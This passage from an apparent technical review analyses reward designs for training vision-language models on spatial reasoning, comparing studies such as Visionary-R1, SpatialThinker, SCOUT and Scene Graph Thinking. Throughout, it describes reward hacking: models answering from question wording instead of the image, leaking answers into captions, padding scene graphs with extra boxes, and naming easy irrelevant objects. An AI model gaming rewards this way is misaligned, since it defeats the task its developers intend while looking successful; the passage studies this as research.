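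Each question offers two objects, so a model that ignored the new word would pick the same object as before and be wrong wherever it had been right. The GRPO model would have scored 23.7 percent on the reworded depth questions if it had ignored the word. It scored 70.5 percent, so it clearly used the word. The fine-tuned model would have scored 40.5 percent on the distance questions if it had ignored the word. It scored 47.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

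Some evidence suggests that outcome-based training left the model less prone to this shortcut than imitation did, but it comes from one question type, one pair of words and one small model. The study separately supports scene-graph prompting for the two larger models and outcome rewards for the small one. It provides no evidence about rewarding scene graphs, because no model in it received such a reward.

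### The shortcut behind Visionary-R1

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion about outcome rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 272,600 questions from 11 public datasets covering photographs, charts, tables, documents, diagrams and mathematics. In the plain GRPO version, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer and received rewards for answering correctly and following the format.

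According to Xia and colleagues, the model learned to answer easy training questions with very short reasoning that contained little information, and then failed on harder ones. In their example, the model had to count the entries in a table with a p-value lower than 0.50. It wrote little more than that it needed to count the numbers, and got the answer wrong. They conclude that it had learned to ignore the image and answer from patterns in the question.

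The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, consisting of sample outputs, benchmark scores and a link between longer reasoning and better accuracy. Xia and colleagues didn't test the claim more directly by removing the image or rewording the questions. Short reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is using a shortcut. The GRPO model that Ji and colleagues trained wrote no reasoning at all, yet it performed fairly well on reworded questions.

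### A reward for a sufficient description

Xia and colleagues responded by making the model describe the image before reasoning about it. To reward the description, they give the caption and the question, without the image, to the language part of the same model. If it answers correctly, the caption earns a point:

reward = answer + format + 0.1 × caption

Each term is 0 or 1, so a sufficient caption raises the reward of a correct, well-formatted response from 2 to 2.1. When all the answers in a group are right, GRPO's normalisation cancels the 0.1 weight, so the caption term counts for more than its weight suggests. A sufficient caption earns the extra 0.1 even if the answer that follows is wrong.

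The table shows results on two visual mathematics benchmarks (MathVista and MathVision) and two broader ones. To save computing time, Xia and colleagues tested the parts of the method by training on single datasets, using chart questions for the two mathematical benchmarks and questions about photographs for the other two.

| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
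| None | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| All data: supervised fine-tuning | 54.6 | 7.0 | 61.9 | 80.7 |
| All data: plain GRPO | 61.8 | 20.3 | 54.3 | 78.6 |
| All data: Visionary-R1 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 84.1 |
| Single dataset: plain GRPO | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
| Single dataset: GRPO with unrewarded captions | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
| Single dataset: Visionary-R1 | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

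Trained on all the data, Visionary-R1 beat plain GRPO by 4.4 to 12.2 points. Plain GRPO was slightly better than the untrained model on three benchmarks and 3.5 points worse on MMBench (this figure is from the paper's table; the text gives 1.5).

In the single-dataset results, asking for a caption without rewarding its content added 3.9 points on average, and rewarding the caption added another 2.1. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the output format.

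Even the 2.1 points may not all come from the reward. GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Visionary-R1 gradually reduces this penalty to zero during training. With the penalty fixed at its usual strength, the full method scored only 60.9 on MathVista and 19.3 on MathVision, less than 2 points above plain GRPO. Training collapsed midway, and the model produced long, meaningless text. Reducing the penalty for plain GRPO made almost no difference. Xia and colleagues don't state which penalty they used for the version with unrewarded captions, so a difference in penalty may explain part of the gap between that version and the full method.

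### Can a caption leak the answer?

The caption reward checks that a reader could answer the question from the caption. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the caption is a useful description, however, because the reader has at least two other ways of being right.

The simpler one is to put the answer in the caption. The model did this when Xia and colleagues fixed the penalty at a fifth of its usual strength. It wrote a short piece of reasoning where the caption belonged and left the reasoning section empty. To prevent this, Xia and colleagues instruct the caption reader to reply "Hacking Sample" if the caption contains answers, explanations or reasoning. They don't report how often this filter works, and the small model being trained is also the one that applies it.

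For some questions, no filter could separate describing the image from leaking the answer. One of the paper's examples asks about online sales in 2018, and the expected answer is 23.2. The model's caption states that online sales rose to 23.2 percent, which accurately describes the chart but also gives away the answer, much as "cup - left of - plate" does in a scene graph.

In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained one model both as an observer that writes a caption and as a solver that answers the question. They rewarded the observer when the solver succeeded, but a separate model cancelled the reward if the caption gave away the answer. Without this filter, average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 48.7 percent, although it rose on two of them, so the filter seems to help slightly.

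The reader can also answer correctly despite a poor caption. About 115,000 of the questions used to train Visionary-R1 are multiple-choice, so a guess will often earn the reward, and the reader will answer others from general knowledge. *CapRL* (2025), which trains caption writers with a similar reward, reports the same problem. It compared 20,000 questions that leaked their answers with 20,000 filtered ones, and training on the leaking questions led to scores 1.1 percent lower on average. Xia and colleagues combined their datasets without filtering.

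### Does the answer depend on the caption?

Even a perfect caption wouldn't show that the model's final answer depends on it. The reward shows that a reader could use the caption without seeing the image, but the model can see the image when it writes its answer. The mixed policy from the toy example would earn the full caption reward because it describes the picture accurately, even though it answers by a shortcut.

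Miao and colleagues found that when their solver could see the image from the start of training, it tended to ignore the caption. They therefore hid the image for the first 40 of 200 training steps. Without this phase, average accuracy fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Hiding the image throughout training also lowered accuracy, to 47.7 percent, probably because captions leave out some of what the image shows. Visionary-R1's training never hides the image, so nothing in it forces the model to answer from its captions.

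One of the outputs that Xia and colleagues chose as an illustration reaches a correct answer that does not follow from the reasoning as written. The question asks for the top predator in a food web. The caption correctly explains that the arrows point from prey to predator. The model then searches for organisms with no arrows pointing towards them, which by that convention would be at the bottom of the web, but it still concludes correctly that birds are the top predator.

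A single example doesn't show how common this is, and Xia and colleagues didn't edit captions to find out. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that misleading captions lowered the accuracy of open models on simple visual questions. But the experimenters supplied those captions, so the result doesn't show whether a model relies on captions it writes itself.

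The reward might still improve perception, which was the supporters' best reply to the toy example. Accuracy alone can't confirm this. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) argues that a higher benchmark score doesn't show whether vision or reasoning improved. Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.1 sort a 7-billion-parameter model's mistakes on one mathematical benchmark by cause. Plain GRPO reduced perception errors by 7.6 percent compared with the untrained model, while their method, which has a separate caption reward, reduced them by 39.2 percent. The sorting depends on GPT-5.1's judgment, but the difference is large.

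### Scores from other groups

In a separate study, Batra and colleagues compared Visionary-R1 with its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on five spatial benchmarks. Visionary-R1 scored 3.3, 4.9 and 9.9 points higher on three and about the same on the other two. The researchers also trained the base model with plain GRPO on about 7,000 spatial questions. Visionary-R1 beat that model on the same three benchmarks and lost on the other two, one of which came from the same source as the GRPO model's training data. Because the two models were trained on different data, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the caption reward, but the results suggest that some of Visionary-R1's improvement carries over to spatial questions.

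Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, found the opposite on seven other benchmarks, where Visionary-R1 averaged 33.9 percent and its untrained base model 35.5 percent. Differences in prompts or in how a program extracts the answers may explain some of this. Li and colleagues didn't retrain Visionary-R1 on their own data because they believed its caption reward came from an undisclosed external model, but it comes from Visionary-R1's own language part.

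Their own method is a better test of the idea. It too rewards a description if the model can answer from it without the image, and they compared it with outcome-only training on the same 47,000 questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the outcome reward alone raised the average from 35.5 to 47.1 percent, and adding the description reward raised it to 48.8. The description reward added 1.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter version and 3.5 for a model from another family. These gains are modest, and for both Qwen models most of the improvement came from the outcome reward.

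Li and colleagues also measured how often a model answered correctly after writing a description from which another model could not answer the question. They called this the language shortcut rate. The description reward was intended to prevent shortcuts, but it barely changed this rate. In a simple average over the seven benchmarks, the rate was 8.4 percent with the reward and 9.1 percent without it for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 8.7 percent in both cases for the larger model. The paper's own averages, which appear to use a different weighting, are 9.4 percent with the reward and 10.4 without it for the smaller model, and 9.8 and 10.1 for the larger one. The measure is imperfect, since a model may have seen a detail in the image that it left out of its description.

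### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because Ji and colleagues compare GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, while Xia and colleagues compare it with the untrained model and their own method. Their findings are more similar than their conclusions. In the Visionary-R1 results, plain GRPO also beat supervised fine-tuning on the two mathematical benchmarks, by 7.2 and 13.3 points, though it lost on the other two. And the GRPO model in Ji and colleagues' study lost accuracy when the wording changed.

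The models had different amounts to gain. PaLI-Gemma2 began far below chance on distance questions, so learning to answer in the expected way could raise its score a lot. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had no such obvious weakness on Xia and colleagues' benchmarks. But the choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because plain GRPO has worked better on Qwen2.5-VL-3B elsewhere. Miao and colleagues used it to train the model on 39,000 questions and raised its average over eight benchmarks from 34.9 to 38.0 percent, with gains of about 2 points each on MathVista, MathVision and MMStar.

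That makes the data a likely cause. Ji and colleagues trained and tested on spatial questions, so their model's training applied in large part directly to the test. Xia and colleagues trained on an unfiltered mixture and attribute the shortcut to its easy questions. This is plausible, since an outcome reward gives no extra credit for looking or reasoning more carefully on questions the model already gets right.

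The studies also used different output formats. Xia and colleagues required a chain of thought, which may have lowered plain GRPO's accuracy, since such text often does so on spatial questions. They don't report training a version that answered immediately, which would have tested this. Ji and colleagues' GRPO version of PaLI-Gemma2 did answer immediately, so it couldn't show the empty reasoning that Xia and colleagues took as a sign of trouble. Only a shifted test could have revealed any shortcuts it relied on.

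The tests also detect different things. Changing "closer" to "farther" checks for one shortcut, reliance on the wording, while the benchmarks in the Visionary-R1 study differ from the training data in subject, image style and type of question at once. A low score on those benchmarks might come from a shortcut or from mathematics the model never learned.

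## Rewarding scene graphs directly in SpatialThinker

Visionary-R1 and Vision-SR1 reward a description if a reader can answer the question from it. A scene graph allows a more direct check, because a program can compare it with a graph that people made for the same picture. The reward then depends on the graph's accuracy rather than on whether it leads a reader to the answer.

### Matching, overlap and recall

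The program first has to work out which written object corresponds to which true one. The model may list the plate before the cup, call the cup a mug, or list three cups where there is only one. Graders usually assign a cost to every possible pair, which is low if the names are similar and the boxes overlap. In SpatialThinker the cost is

cost = 2 × (1 − name similarity) + (1 − overlap)

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost.

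Overlap is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch. Suppose the model places the cup's box 10 pixels too far right and 5 pixels too low. The true box and the written box each cover 4,200 square pixels and share 3,250, so the overlap is 3,250 / 5,150, or 0.63. Moving the larger plate's box 10 pixels right leaves an overlap of 0.88.

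A strict grader counts a relation as found if both object names and the relation match the annotation and both boxes overlap the annotated boxes by at least half. Recall is the share of annotated relations that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's relations that match an annotation. If annotators listed 6 relations and the model writes 40, including 5 of those 6, its recall is 83 percent and its precision is 12.5 percent.

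### When the graph is the whole task

*Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces R1-SGG, a method that uses recall as a reward for models that write only a scene graph. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on VG150, a version of Visual Genome with 150 object types and 50 relation types. The last column gives results for the same models on PSG, a dataset with its own annotations and a different set of labels.

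| Training on VG150 | Unusable outputs, VG150 | Recall, VG150 | Recall, PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.5% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| GRPO | 0.04% | 18.3% | 13.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.08% | 23.8% | 9.1% |

GRPO made the graphs much better, partly by making more of them usable. If the fine-tuned model's unusable outputs had been as good as its usable ones, its recall would have been about 16 percent instead of 9.6 percent. That difference would account for a little under half of the gain from adding GRPO.

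Fine-tuning before GRPO helped on VG150 but hurt on PSG. Imitation probably taught the model some of VG150's labeling habits, which didn't carry over.

Chen, Wu and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for similar names and imperfect boxes, so that the model got feedback even when no relation was exactly right. Recall fell from 23.8 to 21.9 percent, and mean recall, which gives rare relation types the same weight as common ones, fell by about half, from 11.4 to 5.6 percent. They conclude that a reward should match the measure used in testing, even if the model then gets feedback less often. Partial credit may also have let the model earn some reward for writing a common relation where a rarer one was correct.

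These experiments show that GRPO can teach a model to write better graphs. They don't test whether better graphs lead to better answers, because the graph is the final output and its score is in effect an outcome reward.

### Overfilled graphs

A recall reward does not penalize a model for adding relations. Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin (2026) tested R1-SGG on PSG in *SceneGraphVLM*. The model recovered 36.4 percent of the annotated relations, but only 10.5 percent of the relations it generated matched an annotation.

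They changed the reward to discourage this. The new reward keeps R1-SGG's terms for format, objects and recall, and adds precision and F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high. It also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the share of objects and relations that match nothing. They tested the parts of this reward on video, where the model is also given the graph it wrote for the previous frame. All the GRPO versions start from the same fine-tuned model, which has only 0.8 billion parameters.

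| Training | Relation precision | Relation recall | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.4% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| GRPO with format, object and recall rewards | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.0% |
| Precision and F1 added | 22.4% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| Penalties added | 29.5% | 20.2% | 22.7% |

The recall-based reward raised recall by 5 points and lowered precision by about 1 point. The full reward raised precision to 29.5 percent and kept recall almost as high as the recall-based reward did.

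Precision is an imperfect measure of accuracy, however, because annotators leave out many true relations. If a photograph shows a lamp above a table and no annotator recorded that relation, a model that mentions it loses points. Rewarding precision also gives the model an incentive to write very little. Makarov and colleagues removed images with no annotated relations from their data so that the model wouldn't learn to leave relations out.

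Other designs limit overfilling at different points. *SGG-R³* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the model first list the types of object in the picture and scores that list by F1, so naming absent objects lowers the score. It also rewards groups of relations that are close in meaning to the annotated ones. As published, part of the formula for this reward divides the number of relations the model writes in a group by the number of annotated ones, with no upper limit, so a model could raise its score by repeating similar relations.

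### SpatialThinker's reward

SpatialThinker uses the graph as a step towards an answer, so it can test whether rewarding the graph improves the answer. Batra and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The questions were multiple-choice, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them from Visual Genome's graphs. The reward is

total = valid × (0.1 × format + 0.2 × count + 0.5 × accuracy + correct × 0.2 × spatial)

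"Valid" is 1 if the response has all its sections in order and a program can read the graph, and 0 otherwise. "Correct" is 1 if the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise, so the spatial term adds nothing to the reward when the answer is wrong (correctness gating).

The count score compares how many objects and relations the model wrote with how many the true graph contains. It falls in proportion to the error, whether the model wrote too many or too few, and objects make up 70 percent of it. The spatial score is the average overlap of the matched boxes, measured with Complete IoU, which also accounts for the boxes' proportions and the distance between their centers. This gives the model some guidance even when two boxes don't touch.

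For the cup question, the true graph has two objects and one relation. The two slightly misplaced boxes have a spatial score of about 0.75.

| Response | Format | Count | Accuracy | Spatial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, "cup - left of - plate" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Right answer, "cup - right of - plate" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Right answer, ten unrelated objects added | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
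| Wrong answer, "cup - left of - plate" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Right answer, unreadable graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two responses earn the same reward, although one has the relation backwards. The program counts the relations and checks that each has a subject, a relation and an object, but never compares them with the true ones. Only the boxes earn points for being right, though object names affect which boxes the program compares.

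A model can earn some of the remaining score without looking at the image. To keep the graphs relevant, Batra and colleagues reduced each true graph to the objects and relations that the question mentions, so a model can often work out from the wording which objects to list and how many. Placing the boxes does require the image, but a model could place them well and still choose its answer by a shortcut, as with the mixed policy in the toy example.

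The gate also doesn't cover the count reward, so a response with a wrong answer can still earn up to 0.2. Even when every response to a question is wrong, the model can still learn to write a graph closer to the right size.

### How the box reward nearly ruined the model

Batra and colleagues reached this design after simpler versions failed. The table shows accuracy on their own validation questions as they added each part.

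| Reward and data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Format and accuracy | 74.9% |
| Spatial reward added | 23.7% |
| Count reward added | 61.7% |
| Gating added, graph limited to relevant objects | 76.3% |
| Training data filtered | 87.9% |

Adding the spatial reward alone lowered the model's accuracy to chance, which is 25 percent because each question has four options. The model had learned to earn the reward by filling its graph with boxes. The matching step picks the best available box for each true object and ignores the rest, so an extra box can raise the reward but never lower it. If one guess in ten overlaps an object well, thirty guesses will include at least one good box 96 percent of the time.

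This is clear reward hacking, and it made both the graphs and the answers worse. Batra and colleagues blame the clutter of irrelevant objects. The spatial reward was also easy to earn without answering correctly, and models often maximise an easy reward and neglect a harder one, as Liu and colleagues found with GRPO. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from responses that never reached a readable answer.

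The count reward penalized extra boxes and recovered most of the lost accuracy. But a model rewarded for plausible-looking graphs of the right size was still 13 points less accurate than one rewarded only for format and answers. According to Batra and colleagues, it was learning to describe the whole scene, including background objects irrelevant to the question. They also saw accuracy fall during training when the rewards were too detailed, as responses turned into templates that scored well on each part of the reward.

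The next step solved the problem, but it combined gating with limiting the graph to relevant objects, so the table can't show how much gating contributed. Limiting the graph may have accounted for most of the improvement.

Accuracy was 1.4 points higher with the complete reward than with the outcome and format rewards alone. On 692 validation questions, that is about ten more correct answers, too few to rule out chance. Filtering the data produced a larger rise of 11.6 points. Batra and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the questions and discarded those where its answers suggested that the label was wrong or ambiguous, which would help any training method. In their main comparison, models trained on the filtered data without any graph reward scored 86.7 percent (3 billion parameters) and 87.1 percent (7 billion).

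The paper's validation scores are inconsistent. The finished 7-billion-parameter model scores 92.8 percent in the main comparison but 84.7 percent in an appendix. A 3-billion-parameter model with the full reward scores 92.5 percent in the main comparison but 76.0 percent in a test of the count reward's weights. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one table than across tables.

In that test of weights, removing the number of relations from the count score lowered accuracy from 76.0 to 74.9 percent, a difference of about eight questions. This is slight evidence that the only part of the reward that depends on how many relations the model writes matters little.

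### Four ways of training on the same data

The main comparison is more favorable to the graph reward. It covers eight spatial benchmarks and six with more general questions, many about real-world scenes. One of the spatial benchmarks is the validation set. All the trained models used the same questions.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 62.8% |
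| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| GRPO, outcome and format rewards | 62.0% | 67.2% |
| GRPO, full SpatialThinker reward | 65.9% | 70.5% |

GRPO with the full reward scored 3.9 points higher than GRPO without it for the smaller model and 3.3 points higher for the larger one. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less fair, because fine-tuning trained the models to give only answers and updated only a small set of added weights, while GRPO updated the whole network.

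Batra and colleagues later trained a 30-billion-parameter model with the full reward and raised its average from 68.1 to 74.5 percent. They had too little computing power to train an outcome-only version, so this result doesn't show what the graph reward contributed at that size.

The full reward's advantage extends beyond the validation questions, which resemble the training questions most closely. On the other spatial benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.9 points over its untrained version with the outcome and format rewards and 8.6 with the full reward. On the six general benchmarks, the corresponding gains were 1.9 and 5.3 points for this model and 4.9 and 7.6 for the smaller one.

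This is good evidence of transfer, and the pattern of gains suggests what transferred. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the full reward had its biggest advantage among the general benchmarks on VStarBench, which tests whether a model can find and recognise important objects in complex scenes. The model scored 81.7 percent with the full reward, 73.9 percent with only the outcome and format rewards, and 75.9 percent before training. The full reward also beat the outcome and format rewards by 5.7 points on HallusionBench, which tests resistance to misleading images and text. The two versions were nearly equal, at 76.3 and 76.2 percent, on RoboSpatial-Home, which tests understanding of how objects are arranged in homes.

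A model trained to place boxes accurately should get better at finding objects, so the VStarBench result fits the supporters' best reply to the toy example. Better perception can make answers more accurate whether or not those answers depend on the written graph.

The Lego Puzzles test produced a similar contrast. Its questions about brick arrangements and sequences of building steps are unlike anything in the training data. Training with the outcome and format rewards lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 35.8 to 29.7 percent, while the full reward raised it to 37.7. Supervised fine-tuning did almost as well, at 36.6, and for the smaller model it did slightly better than the full reward.

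The full reward didn't improve every score. On BLINK's relative depth questions, which ask which of two marked points is nearer the camera, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 percent with it and 75.0 percent without it. The test has 124 questions, so the difference is three answers. On CV-Bench's depth questions, the full reward raised scores by 1.9 points for the larger model and 15.7 for the smaller one. The reward doesn't score depth directly, since the boxes are two-dimensional, which may explain why its effect on depth varies so much.

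### The baseline that wrote no graph

These gains may not all come from the graph reward. According to an appendix, the outcome-only models wrote a reasoning trace and then an answer. It describes no scene graph for these models. The SpatialThinker models also described the image and wrote a graph before reasoning, so the two groups differed in what they wrote as well as in what they were rewarded for.

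The difference in format could matter a good deal. In the single-dataset tests of Visionary-R1, asking for a caption without rewarding its content produced about two thirds of the improvement over plain GRPO. Ji and colleagues raised the CV-Bench score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 7.6 points just by prompting it for a scene graph first. On the same benchmark and model, SpatialThinker's full reward beat outcome-only training by 5.5 points. These two figures can't be subtracted, because the set-ups differ and because asking for the graph and answer in a single prompt lowered accuracy in Ji and colleagues' study. But they make it quite possible that much of the gain comes from writing a graph, whether or not it is rewarded.

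The ablation may be the fairer test. It adds reward components one at a time, which suggests that all its models, including the first, used the graph format. If so, rewarding the content of the graph improved accuracy by only 1.4 points on the unfiltered data. The effect might be larger with cleaner labels, but the ablation was not repeated on the filtered data. To settle this, researchers could train a model on the filtered questions, requiring it to write the full graph but rewarding only its format and answer, and test it on all 14 benchmarks.

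The 3.3 and 3.9 points are therefore good evidence for the whole method, which combines a graph format with graph rewards, but weak evidence for the reward alone.

### Right answers after wrong relations

Batra and colleagues also checked how often right answers followed good graphs. They compared the 7-billion-parameter model's graphs with the true ones, dividing the number of items in both graphs by the number in either. The average was 0.96 for object names and 0.32 for relations. The high object score is less impressive because the true graphs contain only objects named in the question. The low relation score is expected because the reward never checks relations, though exact matching also penalises harmless differences in wording, such as "next to" for "beside".

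They then split the 692 validation questions by whether the graph scored at least 0.5 on relations.

| Relations in the graph | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.5 or more | 232 | 95.3% |
| Score below 0.5 | 460 | 79.4% |

Batra and colleagues describe the graph as "useful but non-load-bearing scaffolding". They take the 16-point gap as a sign that writing the graph helps the model reason. But a clear, simple picture makes both a good graph and a right answer more likely, so a gap would appear even if the model ignored its graph.

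The 79.4 percent doesn't prove that the model ignores the graph either. A graph can miss most of the annotated relations and still contain the one needed to answer the question. The model may also correct an error in its graph in the reasoning that follows. These figures show that right answers don't require graphs that match the annotations, but they don't show whether the answer depends on what the model wrote.

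### Depth and separate credit in SCOUT

*SCOUT* tests a similar idea. The main changes are that its graph gives each object a depth as well as a box, and its training applies each reward mainly to the part of the response that earned it. The model writes a caption, a list of objects with boxes and depths, an analysis, and an answer.

The box reward is the average overlap of the matched boxes, minus 0.2 for every object beyond the true number. This penalty discourages the overfilling that ruined the early version of SpatialThinker, since ten extra boxes would subtract 2 points and perfect boxes add only 1. But the formula doesn't penalize leaving objects out. In the cup example, a model could raise its average from about 0.75 to 0.88 by listing only the plate, whose box is more accurate. SpatialThinker's count reward removes this incentive, because the model loses more for a missing object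 than it gains from the higher average overlap.

The depth reward falls as the written depth departs from the reference:

depth score = exp(−2 × |written depth − reference depth| / reference depth)

An error of 10 percent scores 0.82, and an error of 50 percent scores 0.37. Another model, Depth-Anything-3, estimates the reference depths from the image, so the reward partly measures agreement with that model, including its mistakes.

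The reasoning earns a third reward if the base model can answer correctly from the question and the reasoning, without the image. This is meant to prevent right answers that don't follow from the reasoning. It resembles the caption reward in Visionary-R1, but that reward uses the model in training instead of the base model. As with captions, reasoning that simply states the right answer could also earn the reward.

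*SCOUT* normalises each reward separately and then assigns credit by section:

| Part of the response | Training signal |
|---|---|
| Caption and object list | 30% box and depth scores, 70% format and final answer |
| Analysis | 30% consistency score, 70% format and final answer |
| Answer | Format and final answer only |

In basic GRPO, the reward for a good graph can also reinforce a wrong answer that follows it. In SCOUT, when all the answers to a question are wrong, the model still learns to write better lists, while the answers get no reinforcement. This is an alternative to correctness gating, which would discard the information about the lists, but it still doesn't make the answer depend on the list.

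The 3-billion-parameter version improved on its baseline by 16.85 percent on general spatial benchmarks and 6.3 percent on more complex spatial tasks. These figures don't isolate the effect of the graph rewards, because the model was first trained to imitate worked examples in the new format.

The benchmarks also overlap with the training material. The general score averages results on EmbSpatial, CV-Bench and the depth questions from BLINK. Some of SCOUT's training images come from the EmbSpatial dataset, and some of its training questions follow templates adapted from CV-Bench, so success on those two tests may partly reflect familiar images and wording.

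The results on tasks with several images or video are more informative because SCOUT trained only on single images. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 2.46 percent on ViewSpatial, which tests reasoning from different viewpoints, and 3.13 percent on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which uses video. These gains are much smaller than the 16.85 percent on the general benchmarks, though that figure is for the smaller model.

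## Intermediate rewards given by a model acting as judge

A program can score SpatialThinker's boxes only because people drew boxes on the same photographs. Most pictures have no such annotations, and much of what a model writes before its answer is prose that a program can't easily compare with anything. Developers can instead use a second model as a judge, which reads the intermediate text, sometimes with part of the image, and returns a score. This removes the need for annotated graphs, but the judge's mistakes become part of the reward.

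### Two judges for a tagged chain of thought

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph Thinking*, started with supervised fine-tuning on 120,000 examples produced by other models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B listed the objects in each image with their boxes and attributes, then looked for parts in an enlarged crop of each object. Other models estimated each object's distance from the camera, and the pipeline added relations. A language model turned pieces of these scene graphs into questions with worked reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro checked 1,000 of the raw graphs and rated 94.5 percent of the objects and 92.9 percent of the relations correct.

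The trained model reasons in prose and tags each object it mentions with a box and a depth range, instead of writing a separate graph. For the cup question, it would tag the cup and the plate, note that the cup's horizontal range lies to the left of the plate's, and answer yes.

GRPO followed, on 26,000 questions, with two judges. The grounding judge is a vision-language model that sees only the part of the image inside one box, along with the name the model gave the object. It returns 1 if the crop shows that object with the stated attributes and no other clear object, and 0 otherwise. The relevance judge is a language model that doesn't see the image at all. It reads the question, the correct answer and the list of objects mentioned, and works out how many objects the question calls for. It then gives each mentioned object a score of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 or 0, from an exact match down to an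 irrelevant or contradictory one. The total reward is

total = (sum of grounding scores / objects mentioned) + (sum of relevance scores / objects called for) + accuracy + format

Yang and colleagues do not reward relations directly. They argue that no single relation is the right one to require, because two objects can stand in several valid relations at once. For example, a cup can be left of a plate, beside it and nearer the window. But any sound line of reasoning has to involve certain objects, so they score the objects as a proxy for the reasoning. This is a good reason not to require a particular relation, but a weaker reason not to check whether the relations a model states are true, which a judge could do by looking at both objects together. As in SpatialThinker, a response that puts the cup on the wrong side of the plate can get full marks for its objects.

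### Correct boxes around irrelevant objects

The ablation covers the 3-billion-parameter model. CV-Bench 2D contains the counting and relation questions, and CV-Bench 3D the depth and distance questions.

| Training | VStarBench | CV-Bench 2D | CV-Bench 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2 | 75.5 | 69.7 |
| Then plain GRPO (accuracy and format) | 85.9 | 76.2 | 69.3 |
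| GRPO with grounding reward | 85.0 | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| GRPO with relevance reward | 87.1 | 76.9 | 71.5 |
| GRPO with both | 89.0 | 77.8 | 72.3 |

All the GRPO versions start from the same fine-tuned model and write in the same format, so this comparison is cleaner than SpatialThinker's, where the outcome-only baseline apparently wrote no graph.

The grounding reward on its own lowered all three scores. Yang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the model attends to prominent objects that are irrelevant to the question. The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the model boxes the small cup correctly 60 percent of the time, the plate 90 percent, and a large window and a lamp 95 percent each. Its average grounding score is 0.75 if it mentions the cup and the plate, and 0.95 if it mentions the window and the lamp instead. The model therefore earns more reward by describing the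 window and the lamp, unless looking at the cup and the plate raises its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

The relevance reward changes this by giving the cup and plate together an extra point and the window and lamp nothing. But there is still an incentive to pad, because irrelevant objects aren't penalized. A response that mentions all four objects keeps the full relevance point and raises its grounding average to 0.85, for a total of 1.85, compared with 1.75 for the cup and plate alone. The relevance sum also has no upper limit as published, and the scoring rubric doesn't cover repeats, so a model might gain by naming the cup twice.

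The intermediate reward also doesn't depend on a correct final answer. A response that finds both objects but answers wrongly earns 2 points before the format reward, while one that answers correctly without finding a correct or relevant object earns 1.

Despite these gaps, the two rewards together beat plain GRPO by 3.1, 1.6 and 3.0 points. The VStarBench gain is only about six of 191 questions. The CV-Bench 3D gain is more reliable, at about 36 of 1,200. Neither judge checks the depth figures, so the rewards didn't teach depth directly. The gain more likely comes from a better choice of objects.

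Part of the gain may also come from information about the correct answer contained in the relevance reward. The relevance judge's instructions include a question about what drink is in a glass, where the correct answer is "soda", and give full marks for mentioning the glass and the soda. A model that wrote "milk" would lose marks for contradicting the answer. On questions like this, the relevance reward partly repeats the outcome reward on a finer scale. The overlap is much smaller for the cup question, whose answer names no new object.

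The fine-tuning stage contributed more than half of the total improvement on every benchmark. Fine-tuning on the same data without the reasoning gave scores of 79.1, 72.8 and 66.4, so the tagged reasoning added 4.1, 2.7 and 3.3 points, about as much as the judges added later. Tagging object names without boxes or depths slightly lowered both CV-Bench scores.

### Practice for the benchmark

The large VStarBench gain is weak evidence of transfer. Of the 26,000 questions used for GRPO, 20,000 came from the V\* training set, the companion to that benchmark, so the model trained on the kind of search the benchmark tests. The comparison between rewards is still fair, since every GRPO version trained on the same questions. SpatialThinker's improvement on VStarBench is better evidence of transfer, because its training questions came from Visual Genome.

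CV-Bench is further from the GRPO data, but not from the fine-tuning data, which included 30,000 questions about left and right, above and below, and front and behind, and 10,000 counting questions. MMStar, a general benchmark, is probably the most distant test. The complete method raised the MMStar score by 2.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues give no MMStar score for plain GRPO, so we can't attribute even this small gain to the judges.

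### Describing the present and predicting the next state

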